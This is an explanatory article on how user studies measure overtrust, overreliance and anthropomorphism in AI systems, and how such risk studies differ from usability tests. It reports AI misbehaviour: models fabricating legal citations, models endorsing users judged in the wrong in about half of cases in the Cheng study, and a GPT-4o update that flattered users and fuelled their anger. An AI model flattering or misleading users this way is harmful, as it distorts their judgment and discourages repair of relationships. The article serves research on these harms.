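# User studies in AI risk evaluation: measuring overtrust, overreliance and anthropomorphism

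## What overtrust, overreliance and anthropomorphism are

In user studies for AI risk evaluation, people use an AI system while researchers measure whether it misleads or harms them. Most safety tests don't involve users; an evaluator sends prompts to a model and scores the replies. But some risks depend on what a person does with a reply, and research on these risks often uses three concepts. Overtrust means believing a system is more reliable or better-intentioned than it is. Overreliance means acting on a system's output when the output is wrong and the person could have done better without it. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to the system, such as feelings, intentions or understanding.

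In 2023, lawyers filed a court brief that cited six nonexistent cases. A large language model had generated the citations, and the lawyers did not know they were false. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the incident as a sign that even skilled professionals accept wrong answers that sound plausible.

The lawyers showed overreliance when they filed the brief, because they acted on a wrong output that a search for each case would have exposed. Overtrust concerns what they believed beforehand, for instance that a chatbot looks up real cases when it may only be composing likely text. They would have anthropomorphized the chatbot if, for example, they also supposed that it understood the question and would have admitted not knowing the answer. The brief is evidence only of what the lawyers did, so someone would have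 to ask them what they believed.

Each of the three can occur without the others. A lawyer may think a chatbot infallible but do no damage, because a clerk at the firm checks every citation. Another may doubt the chatbot but file its work anyway because the deadline is an hour away. A third may imagine that the chatbot has moods and still verify every word. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons, unrelated to trust, for relying on a system. But their paper also describes overreliance as the consequence of excessive trust, which would exclude the second lawyer. It seems better to define overreliance by the behaviour and treat trust as one possible cause.

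Overtrust and overreliance are mistakes by definition, but anthropomorphism need not be. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the word for treating a system as human-like, whether or not its workings justify it. They also distinguish attributing agency, such as planning and self-control, from attributing experience, such as pain or pleasure. A user can credit a system with competence without crediting it with feelings. A user who thinks a chatbot reasons like a good lawyer is close to overtrust, while one who thinks it gets lonely may face a quite different risk. A study that finds "more anthropomorphism" therefore has to report which kind it found.

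Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, is rejecting correct output in favour of one's own wrong judgment. A lawyer who has read about the six invented cases may reject a sound citation and lose an argument as a result. Psychologists call the general tendency algorithm aversion. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and one's own judgment is wrong, and keeping one's own judgment in the opposite case. A warning that makes users doubt everything will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, and researchers who measure only overreliance will mistake the users' general distrust for good judgment.

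These definitions assume that somebody can establish the right answer. That is easy for a citation, but there may be no agreed standard for advice about a marriage or a career, which makes overreliance much harder to detect. The definitions also describe single decisions, whereas a habit of relying on a chatbot for thinking or company develops over time, and can do so even if every answer is correct.

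### Origins in research on automation

Engineers and psychologists developed most of this vocabulary to describe automation in cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". (In AI safety, "misuse" now usually means deliberate harm.) They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without considering how this affects the remaining workers, and argued that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

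On their account, disuse commonly starts with false alarms, which designers cause by ignoring how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 flight out of 10,000, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds on 1% of normal flights. In 10,000 flights it will sound about 101 times, and about 100 of those alarms will be false. It is reasonable for a crew to learn to ignore such an alarm, but they will then also ignore it when there is a real fault.

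*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. One of the paper's examples of too much trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People can trust a system too much without imagining that it has feelings. At the other extreme, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

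Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Two other properties of trust are important for chatbots. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the machine as a whole. Someone who trusts a chatbot moderately for both spelling and case law may be about right on average, but trust it too little for spelling and too much for case law. General-purpose systems make this mistake more likely because, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, their versatility creates an illusion of universal competence.

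### ELIZA and the polite computer users

Evidence that people treat computers socially is older than the automation papers. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning a user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took such reactions as proof that a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read understanding into a program that lacks it later became known as the ELIZA effect.

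The anecdote is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Berry and Ciston (2024), who study ELIZA's archives, found that Weizenbaum had tidied up the program's best-known printed conversation before publication. They also wondered for a time whether the women in his accounts were composites, but later concluded that they had very probably identified the secretary. Even if every detail is accurate, her request shows only that she wanted privacy, and people also want privacy for a diary without thinking it understands them.

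In an experiment published in 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford had students work through a lesson on a desktop computer, which then tested them and praised its own teaching. Students who rated the computer's performance on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6, while those who rated it on an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5. The first group responded as if they were sparing the computer's feelings, but the researchers did not think the students believed it had any. Their theory, "Computers Are Social Actors", was that social cues trigger automatic responses, which they distinguished from anthropomorphism as a conscious belief.

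Those averages came from ten students in each group. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar attributes this to social responses fading once a technology stops being new, which would be important for chatbots if true. But the experiment cannot establish that explanation, because a chance result in the small original sample would produce the same difference between the studies. Neither study used a machine that holds a conversation.

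### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, includes user studies in AI safety testing. It divides evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system, including whether it works for them and whether it has unintended effects on them. The systemic layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

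Their example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a model states falsehoods. Whether a falsehood deceives anyone depends on who reads it, in what setting, and whether the product labels the text as machine-made, so evaluators have to study readers to find out. Whether misinformation harms public knowledge depends in turn on institutions such as fact-checkers and a trusted press. The three layers have no sharp borders, and evaluators can work on all of them at once.

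Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most tested capability, and few examined human interaction or systemic effects. They left out methods that nobody had yet applied to generative systems, including much of the earlier research on automation, so the shortage reflects a gap in AI evaluation rather than a lack of methods. Researchers have since filled part of this gap by studying chatbot logs and simulated conversations for emotional effects.

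Better capability tests could not have closed this gap. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) give several reasons in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*. Most tests score one reply at a time, so they can miss harms that build up over many replies that are each acceptable. Tests also assume one standard user, although people differ in expertise and state of mind, and models adapt to them. Finally, an evaluator who scores only the text can label a reply manipulative without knowing whether it changed anybody's decision.

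An example with invented numbers shows how an output test can mislead. Chatbot A gives 10 wrong answers in 100 but sounds unsure when it errs, and its users catch 6 of them. Chatbot B gives 6 wrong answers in 100, all in a confident tone, and its users catch 1. B would rank as safer on an output test, but its users accept 5 wrong answers, while A's users accept 4.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that if experiments with people establish that a certain way of writing misleads them, evaluators can then test outputs for it automatically, as an easily measured proxy for the harm.

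### Four research terms

A randomised trial assigns participants to conditions by chance. If researchers toss a coin to decide who gets a warm-sounding chatbot and who gets a plain one, the groups differ at the start only by luck, and the researchers can attribute a large enough difference at the end to the chatbot. If users choose for themselves, lonely people may pick the warm one, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

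Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is named for. Heyselaar treated it as a sign of politeness if participants gave a computer higher ratings when answering on that computer than on a different one. But participants in 2022 may have assumed that all computers share data over the internet, and so have been polite to both machines. In that case, equal scores would not show a lack of politeness.

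Ecological validity is how closely behaviour in a study resembles behaviour in ordinary use. Heyselaar's participants sat in a cubicle and rated a trivia tutor for five euros or course credit. Someone at home asking a chatbot about chest pain has more at stake. Logs of real conversations have much higher ecological validity, but it is hard to establish causes from them.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The politeness questionnaire had 21 items, so at the usual 5% significance threshold, about one would show a difference by chance alone. A researcher who was free to choose afterwards could report that one. Preregistration lets readers check whether this happened.

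### How experts rank the risk

Reported cases of overreliance have increased as AI has spread. In the paper that describes the six false citations, Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They counted an entry only when all three models agreed. This count misses cases where people accepted a wrong answer and never found out it was wrong.

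*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. When the experts chose up to three of 24 risks that worried them most over the next five years, "overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth, but it came twentieth by expected severity.

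Part of the difference may come from who answered. Everyone could name a top concern, but only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. The severity scale probably explains more of it. The scale lists ten areas of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy, but not emotional dependence or the loss of skills. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing concerns that the scale does not fully capture. The panel gave all 24 risks, including those it ranked low, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths, even with practical countermeasures in place. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do.

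The study treats anthropomorphising, trusting and relying on AI as a single risk, so readers cannot tell from the ranking which of the three worried the experts. The experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to this risk. One wrote that the panel was underrating the danger, because these systems are nearly accurate, so people gradually stop being suspicious and then miss a very big error.

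## How a risk study differs from a usability test

Software companies have long tested their products on people before release, usually with usability tests, which measure whether the intended users can reach their goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction. Risk studies test whether a system misleads or harms people. The procedure is much the same in both, with researchers watching people use the system and asking them about it afterwards, so it is easy to mistake a good usability result for evidence of safety.

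### What happens in a usability test

The usual definition of usability comes from ISO 9241-11, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers only "specified users" with "specified goals" in a "specified context of use" (quoted by Userfocus, a design consultancy). ISO (1998) used three criteria, which were effectiveness (how far people achieve their goals), efficiency (what resources they use) and satisfaction (how acceptable they find the product). The second edition, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), divides effectiveness into accuracy and completeness, and includes time, effort, money and materials under efficiency.

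Suppose a company has built a chatbot for legal research. In a usability test, a researcher might ask a lawyer to find three precedents for a motion and draft a paragraph that cites them. The researcher notes whether the lawyer finishes, how long it takes and where the lawyer gets stuck, and may also ask the lawyer to describe their thoughts while working ("thinking aloud"). If the lawyer can't find the button that exports citations, the team moves it where it is easier to see.

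Afterwards the lawyer might fill in the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire that John Brooke devised at the Digital Equipment Corporation in 1986. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five are favourable, such as that the system was easy to use, and five are unfavourable, such as that it was unnecessarily complex. Each favourable statement scores its rating minus 1, and each unfavourable one scores 5 minus its rating. The sum is multiplied by 2.5 to give a total from 0 to 100. One favourable statement is that the user felt confident using the system, so a lawyer who feels confident because the chatbot's invented citations look real will give it a higher score.

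Usability tests often have only a handful of participants, which is enough to find common faults in an interface. If a fault affects each user with probability *p*, a test with *n* users will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In 1993 Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer estimated an average *p* of 31% across several projects, which means that five users would reveal a typical fault about 84% of the time. A team does not need to know exactly how many customers would miss an export button, because seeing two people miss it is reason enough to move it. But five users are too few to reliably find rare harms. By the same formula, a harm that affects 1 user in 100 has only a 5% chance of appearing in such a test.

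These practices are conventions. ISO (2018) does not prescribe a testing method, and some usability tests are much larger and more rigorous than the one described here.

### Differences in design

The table compares a typical usability test with a well-designed risk study.

| | Usability test | Risk study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can people reach their goals with the product? | Does using the system mislead or harm people? |
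| Decision it serves | What to change in the design | Whether to release the system, and with what safeguards |
| Outcome | Task completion, time, effort, satisfaction | Accepted errors, false beliefs, harmful intentions, lower well-being |
| Right answer | Researchers can often manage without it | Essential for measuring overreliance; other harms need another standard |
| Sample | A few intended users | Enough people to estimate a rate, including vulnerable and unintended users |
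| Comparison group | Often none, or users of an earlier design | People without the system, or with a different version of it |
| Duration | Usually one short session | One session for single decisions, days or weeks for habits |
| Failure | People give up, get lost or dislike the product | People end up misled or worse off, even if they finish and are pleased |

The need for a right answer has the largest practical consequences. Suppose one of the lawyer's three precedents does not exist. The lawyer finished the paragraph early and is satisfied with it, so an observer who does not look up the cases will record a success. Looking them up takes legal knowledge, and the chatbot may give each participant a different answer. Researchers who study overreliance can avoid this difficulty by writing some of the answers themselves. They insert an invented case, known as a planted error, and count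 how many lawyers cite it.

When there is no right answer, researchers need another comparison. For example, to find out whether a companion chatbot makes people lonelier, they might compare the loneliness scores of people who used it with those of people who did not, after several weeks.

Usability testers recruit intended users because the company wants the product to work for them, but other people may be at most risk. A tenant facing eviction might use the lawyers' chatbot to save money, and would be less likely than a lawyer to notice if it cited a repealed statute. Risk studies also often fail to consider who is most at risk when choosing participants. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their paper on interaction harms, reviewed 21 studies of how people interact with AI systems that pose some risk. About half examined differences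 between groups of users, but often only after collecting the data. Few set out to study a particular population or otherwise justified their choice of participants.

A comparison group matters because people also make mistakes without AI. If 40% of lawyers cite a bad precedent when they use the chatbot, that suggests the chatbot adds risk if only 10% do so with an ordinary legal database, but not if 40% do. Comparing groups also requires many more participants than finding usability problems does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40% at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers need about 350 people in each group.

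Even if a study shows precisely that 12% of users accept a planted error, someone still has to decide whether that rate means the system has failed. Weidinger and colleagues point out that evaluators always judge results against some standard, such as "safe enough", and that the choice of standard depends partly on values.

### Why people can like a system that misleads them

An error that users overlook does not lower their satisfaction, and may raise it if the wrong answer was quick and clear. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) suggests that fluent, responsive and confident output can make a system pleasant to use while discouraging users from checking its answers. It cites earlier research in which making people think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance but earned lower ratings.

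Islam and colleagues studied CoSLR, a tool they built for systematic literature reviews, which gather and assess the research on a question by a documented method. Language models draft the research questions, search terms and final report. CoSLR pauses until the user approves the search strategy, then again for the choice of papers and the report. Sixty-three people, mainly students and researchers with a background in software engineering, used it for about 15 minutes and then answered a questionnaire. They rated its usability 3.78 out of 5 on average. They also rated how far they trusted the generated summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Of the 63, 22 chose 4 or 5, 22 were neutral, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

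The study cannot establish that those 22 people overtrusted CoSLR. The researchers did not measure the accuracy of the output, so the trust may have been deserved. They also acknowledge that participants may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the three compulsory ones. They did not record whether users skipped any checking, and about 70% of users said they would prefer more options for manual intervention. The study also had no comparison group.

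Still, the usability score alone would not have measured this trust. Requiring approval does not guarantee that users check the work, since they can pass each of CoSLR's checkpoints with a single confirmation. A risk study of CoSLR could plant a false claim in the draft report and record how many people open the cited paper before approving the draft.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides much stronger evidence, because it measured approval and possible harm in the same experiments. It studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its users excessively. The researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models endorsed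 the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did, and others talked to one that disapproved of their behaviour.

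| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with disapproving ones | Imagined conflicts (two experiments) | Real conflicts (live chat) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right, on a 7-point scale | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, on a 7-point scale | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. A product team that compared the two chatbots on these ratings would have released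 the sycophantic one.

One of the experiments with imagined conflicts also varied who participants believed had written the reply. Those who thought it was an AI system trusted the reply less than those who thought it was a person, but the reply influenced their judgment of the conflict just as much. A questionnaire about trust would not have measured this influence. In the other experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the reply. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how far participants felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends, so changing the tone, which is easy for a design team to do, would probably not have removed the harm.

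The experiments have some weaknesses as measurements of harm. The forum's verdict served as the right answer for the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the real ones. Some participants may have been right to feel wronged, in which case the disapproving chatbot misled them. The studies also had no neutral condition, because participants often took "neutral" replies as agreement. The differences in the table may come partly from flattery making people surer of themselves and partly from criticism making them less sure. The researchers measured intentions after one exchange and did not find out whether anyone later apologised to the other person.

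OpenAI had already encountered the problem in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models, and on 28 April it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had run automated tests, hands-on sessions with its own experts, and A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. It judged the A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use.

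Automated tests of OpenAI's update generally looked good, and users seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive response. Its launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

An A/B test has higher ecological validity than most risk studies because people use the product for their own purposes. But OpenAI's test had no outcome that would get worse if the model pleased its users too much. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. Testing the model on the same kind of feedback was therefore unlikely to reveal that it was too agreeable.

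Duration and scale were also problems. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users. A harm affecting 1 in 10,000 of them would reach 50,000 people, but a test with 1,000 users would have only about a 10% chance of including even one of those people.

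OpenAI's account does not measure harm to users, so the case is evidence about testing but not about how much damage the model did. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

### Designing a risk study of overreliance

Ibrahim and colleagues propose designing such studies in three stages: identify the risk, describe the context of use, and choose the evaluation parameters (what to measure and how). One of their examples is overreliance in hiring. The details below are illustrative.

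A team studying the risk that recruiters reject qualified applicants because of a language model's wrong assessments can measure absolute, marginal or residual risk. Suppose recruiters wrongly reject 20 in 100 qualified applicants when they work alone, 26 when they use the model, and 22 when the model also shows a warning. The absolute risk with the model is 26 in 100. The marginal risk, the amount the model adds, is 6 in 100. The residual risk, the amount left after the safeguard, is 22 in 100, which is still 2 more than without the model. An employer deciding whether to adopt the model needs the marginal risk, while a developer deciding whether the warning is adequate needs the residual risk. In their review, Ibrahim and colleagues found that earlier studies often measured absolute risk and more recent ones tended to measure marginal risk.

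Next, the team describes who uses the model, for what, and how. A professional recruiter with 200 applications to read in a morning may rely on it differently from a manager who hires one person a year. It also matters whether the model ranks the applicants, summarises their CVs or answers questions about them. Most of the 21 studies had people read a model's output or hold an open-ended conversation with it, and few had people work with a model on a task. In hiring, the person harmed is the applicant, who never uses the system, so a usability tester would have no reason to recruit them.

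The context also includes whether the user means harm. The recruiter does not, but Ibrahim and colleagues also consider people who use a model to write manipulative messages. They propose comparing college students and experts, each working with and without the model. A usability tester would be pleased if the model made this task easier, but in the risk study that would be the harmful result.

The last stage is choosing the measures. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish the process of using a model from its outcome. They list four types of measure, which the hiring team could apply as follows:

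| Type of measure | Example in the hiring study |
|---|---|
| Behaviour during use | Whether the recruiter opens the full CV, and how long they spend on it |
| Behaviour after use | Whether the recruiter follows the model's recommendation |
| Quality of the result | How many qualified applicants reach the interview |
| Psychological effect | How satisfied the recruiter is, or how much they regret the decision |

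The team could ask a panel of experienced recruiters to agree in advance on which applicants are qualified. It would then plant errors in some of the model's summaries, such as leaving out a required licence listed on the CV. It would randomly assign recruiters to work alone, with the model, or with the model and the warning. Most of the summaries should be correct, so that recruiters do not learn to distrust the model during the study and the team can also detect underreliance.

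No team can test every risk in every context, so Ibrahim and colleagues intend the framework partly to help evaluators make clear what they have left out. For example, a study of professional recruiters using a summarising tool would not show what happens when an occasional user asks a general chatbot to pick the best candidate.

### How far the two overlap

A usability specialist could object that this comparison sets a good risk study against a poor usability test. ISO's definition of effectiveness includes accuracy, so a tester who counts an invented precedent as a success has not measured effectiveness properly. The 2018 edition of the standard also has an annex on avoiding harm from use. Many usability researchers study errors and whether people notice and correct them. Weidinger and colleagues treat usability as part of evaluating human interaction, and the measures that Ibrahim and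 colleagues list for psychological effects include usability metrics and satisfaction surveys.

Usability tests and risk studies can use the same techniques. A usability test that included planted errors and a comparison group could measure overreliance well. The main difference is what organisations have used these techniques for. Weidinger and colleagues remark that user testing has historically focused on product development rather than on evaluating risks. They add that companies do not commonly publish such tests, perhaps for commercial reasons, so evaluators have little to compare a new system with. But they also note that product teams often have the necessary expertise and infrastructure, and suggest that these teams could evaluate risks as well.

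For the legal chatbot, a combined study could begin with the same lawyers, tasks and satisfaction questionnaire. Planting one invented case and recording who cites it would add little to the cost. CoSLR's developers learned about their users' trust from a single item in a questionnaire mostly about usability. Recruiting several hundred people, a comparison group and some users without legal training would cost much more, and the results might still apply only to that chatbot. Weidinger and colleagues note that user tests of particular applications often do not generalise to other systems, whereas behavioural experiments usually aim at more general findings.

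A risk study that shares participants with a usability test can overestimate overreliance. Lawyers who believe they are helping to improve the chatbot may concentrate on its buttons and menus, and check citations less carefully than they would before filing a real motion. Researchers could reduce this problem by telling participants that accuracy counts and paying them for correct work.

Using the same staff for a risk study and a usability test is harder if they also have to deliver a popular product on time. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the company gave more weight to users' approval. A team that runs a combined study should therefore decide, before seeing any results, how many AI errors accepted by participants would delay the release, regardless of the satisfaction score.

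## Measuring trust and perceived human-likeness with questionnaires and experiments

Researchers can observe overreliance by planting an error and watching what people do, but overtrust and anthropomorphism are beliefs, so researchers usually have to ask about them. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Most of these questionnaires come from research on automation, robots or human relationships. More than half of studies reword them, for instance by changing "the system" to "the artificial intelligence", but few check whether the new version still works.

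### How psychologists build and check a scale

A psychological scale is a set of statements or questions, called items, whose ratings combine into a score. Developers start with more items than they need, try them on a sample of people, keep the ones that work best and test the resulting scale. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) built the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI) this way in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*. They wrote eight items, half about feelings towards language models and half about the models' competence. They tried the items on GPT-4, which produced 800 sets of answers, and then surveyed 1,000 Americans, of whom 521 had used a language model.

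De Duro and colleagues then used factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike. A single underlying attitude, or factor, may explain the answers within each group. The team settled on two factors, which they named "closeness" and "reliance". They dropped two items that were related to both factors and tested the remaining six on a separate part of the sample.

Developers also check reliability, which is how consistently the items measure the same thing. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, its standardised form is

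α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of items, so a long questionnaire can look reliable even if its items are only moderately related. If the average correlation between items is 0.5, alpha is 0.75 for three items and 0.92 for twelve. A common minimum is 0.7, and TILLMI's two factors reached 0.89 and 0.78.

Alpha cannot establish what the items measure, so questionnaire developers compare scores with other evidence. Scores should correlate with measures of similar things (convergent validity) and much less with measures of different things (discriminant validity). They should also differ between groups or situations expected to differ (criterion validity). People who had used language models averaged 14.6 on TILLMI, while those who had not averaged 7.4, close to the minimum of 6. But one item is "I invest plenty of time developing and improving my prompts",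 and people who have never written a prompt will disagree with it however much they trust AI.

Other items have similar problems. Agreeing that "the last word is always mine" raises the trust score, although it describes a user who keeps control. One of the two dropped items was about whether language models work competently and without hallucinations, the belief that matters most for overtrust. De Duro and colleagues argue that the remaining items carry the same information. The two factors also correlate at 0.94, so users' answers probably don't separate closeness from reliance. Reliance here is also self-reported, since nobody observed the participants using a model.

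### The main scales

The most widely used trust scale in AI research comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). Robotics researchers often measure perceived human-likeness with the Godspeed questionnaires, which Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) introduced in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots*. The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), by Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010), measures a person's general tendency to see minds in nonhuman things. The table compares these with TILLMI and the Trust in AI Scale (Choung and colleagues, 2023).

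| Scale | What people rate | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | One system, from 1 to 7 | "The system is deceptive"; "The system is dependable" |
| Trust in AI Scale | One named AI system | That the system "is likely reliable" |
| TILLMI | Language models in general, from 1 to 5 | "I tend to trust more LLMs over other people" |
| Godspeed (anthropomorphism part) | One robot, from 1 to 5 between two opposites | Fake/natural; unconscious/conscious |
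| IDAQ | Machines, animals and natural things, from 0 to 10 | How far the average robot has consciousness |

### Trust and distrust

Seven of the 12 items in the Jian scale express trust and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust correlated at about −0.95 and concluded that they were opposite ends of one continuum. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 items.

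Scharowski and colleagues tested this practice in a preregistered experiment with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, where one system worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The failing car approached a pedestrian at a crossing and did not seem to slow down. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, so the scale can at least distinguish extreme cases.

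Trust and distrust correlated at only −0.70, however, and a one-factor model fitted the answers poorly. A two-factor model fitted better, though one measure of its misfit was 0.103, well above the researchers' adopted limit of 0.06. They recommend reporting trust and distrust separately, but acknowledge that the second factor may come from the wording, because people sometimes misread negative statements.

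A combined score can hide important differences. Someone who has never used a chatbot, and so has little basis for an opinion, might choose 4 for every item and score 4.0. Someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its citations may have well-calibrated trust. That person might choose 6 for every item, which gives a score of 4.3 after the reversal.

The scale is popular despite weaknesses in how it was developed. According to the HRI Scale Database (2025), a George Mason University site that reviews questionnaires for human–robot interaction, the original paper did not define trust or report a test of reliability or validity. Jian and colleagues tested single words but published full statements, and it is unclear whether they tested those statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, also found that the scale is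 skewed towards positive ratings. An average above the midpoint may therefore reflect the questionnaire's bias as well as people's trust in the system.

### Trust in a tool and trust in a partner

Another of Jian's items is "The system has integrity". People can judge whether a satnav is dependable, but it is harder to know what they mean if they say it has integrity. They may be thinking of the company that made it, or just expressing general approval.

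The Trust in AI Scale separates "functionality trust", which is about competence, from "human-like trust", which combines benevolence and integrity. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) tested whether benevolence and integrity should also be separate. The two ratings correlated at 0.97, so the researchers kept them together. The high correlation suggests that people were rating one general impression of the AI's character.

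Trust in an AI system's competence and trust in its intentions can lead to different harms. Researchers need to measure the first when they study wrong answers and the second when they study disclosure or manipulation.

### Problems with measuring human-likeness

The Godspeed anthropomorphism questionnaire has good reliability, with alphas between 0.86 and 0.93 in the studies that Bartneck and colleagues report. But one of its five items runs from "moving rigidly" to "moving elegantly", which doesn't apply to a text chatbot. The pair "artificial/lifelike" appears in both the anthropomorphism and the animacy questionnaires, so the two scores will tend to rise together. A single anthropomorphism score also cannot separate believing that a chatbot can plan from believing that it can feel pain, the distinction that Freire and colleagues emphasise.

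Some scales for human-likeness also measure trust. The Human Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale divides anthropomorphism into several parts, one of which, sociability, includes the word "trustworthy", according to the HRI Scale Database. If researchers used that part to test whether anthropomorphism increases trust, they would find a correlation partly because they had asked about trust twice.

The IDAQ avoids this problem, but it measures the person rather than the system. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory-of-mind in brain and behaviour* describes its 15 main items, which cover consciousness, free will, intentions, emotions and having a mind. Another 15 control items, such as how lethargic the average camera is, help identify people who give high ratings to everything. A high total is still hard to interpret, because attributing emotions to a cow is a different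 kind of judgment from attributing them to a car. A high score also does not show that somebody has mistaken beliefs about chatbots.

### From a trust score to overtrust

As with the trust ratings for CoSLR, a high score is evidence of overtrust only if researchers know how reliable the system is. The good chatbot in the videos made no mistakes, so an average trust of 4.57 out of 7 was hardly excessive. The same score would be harder to judge for a less accurate chatbot, because trust scores and error rates are measured in different units.

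*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) avoided this difficulty by asking participants for probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4o answered short trivia questions, and each model explained its answers. Participants read the question, the answer and the explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Across two experiments, 301 participants each judged 40 questions.

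The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, the probability that the model assigned to its answer being correct. Participants could not see this number. If participants' estimates were less accurate than the model's, the explanation had failed to convey information available inside the model.

The first measure was expected calibration error. Researchers group the estimates into bins, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Suppose a participant gives 20 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 11 (55%) are right. The participant gives another 20 a 60% chance, and 10 (50%) are right. The gaps are 35 and 10 percentage points, so the error is 22.5 points. The measure ignores direction, so someone who was too doubtful could get the same result. Steyvers and colleagues therefore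 also plotted confidence against accuracy, and found that people mostly overestimated the models.

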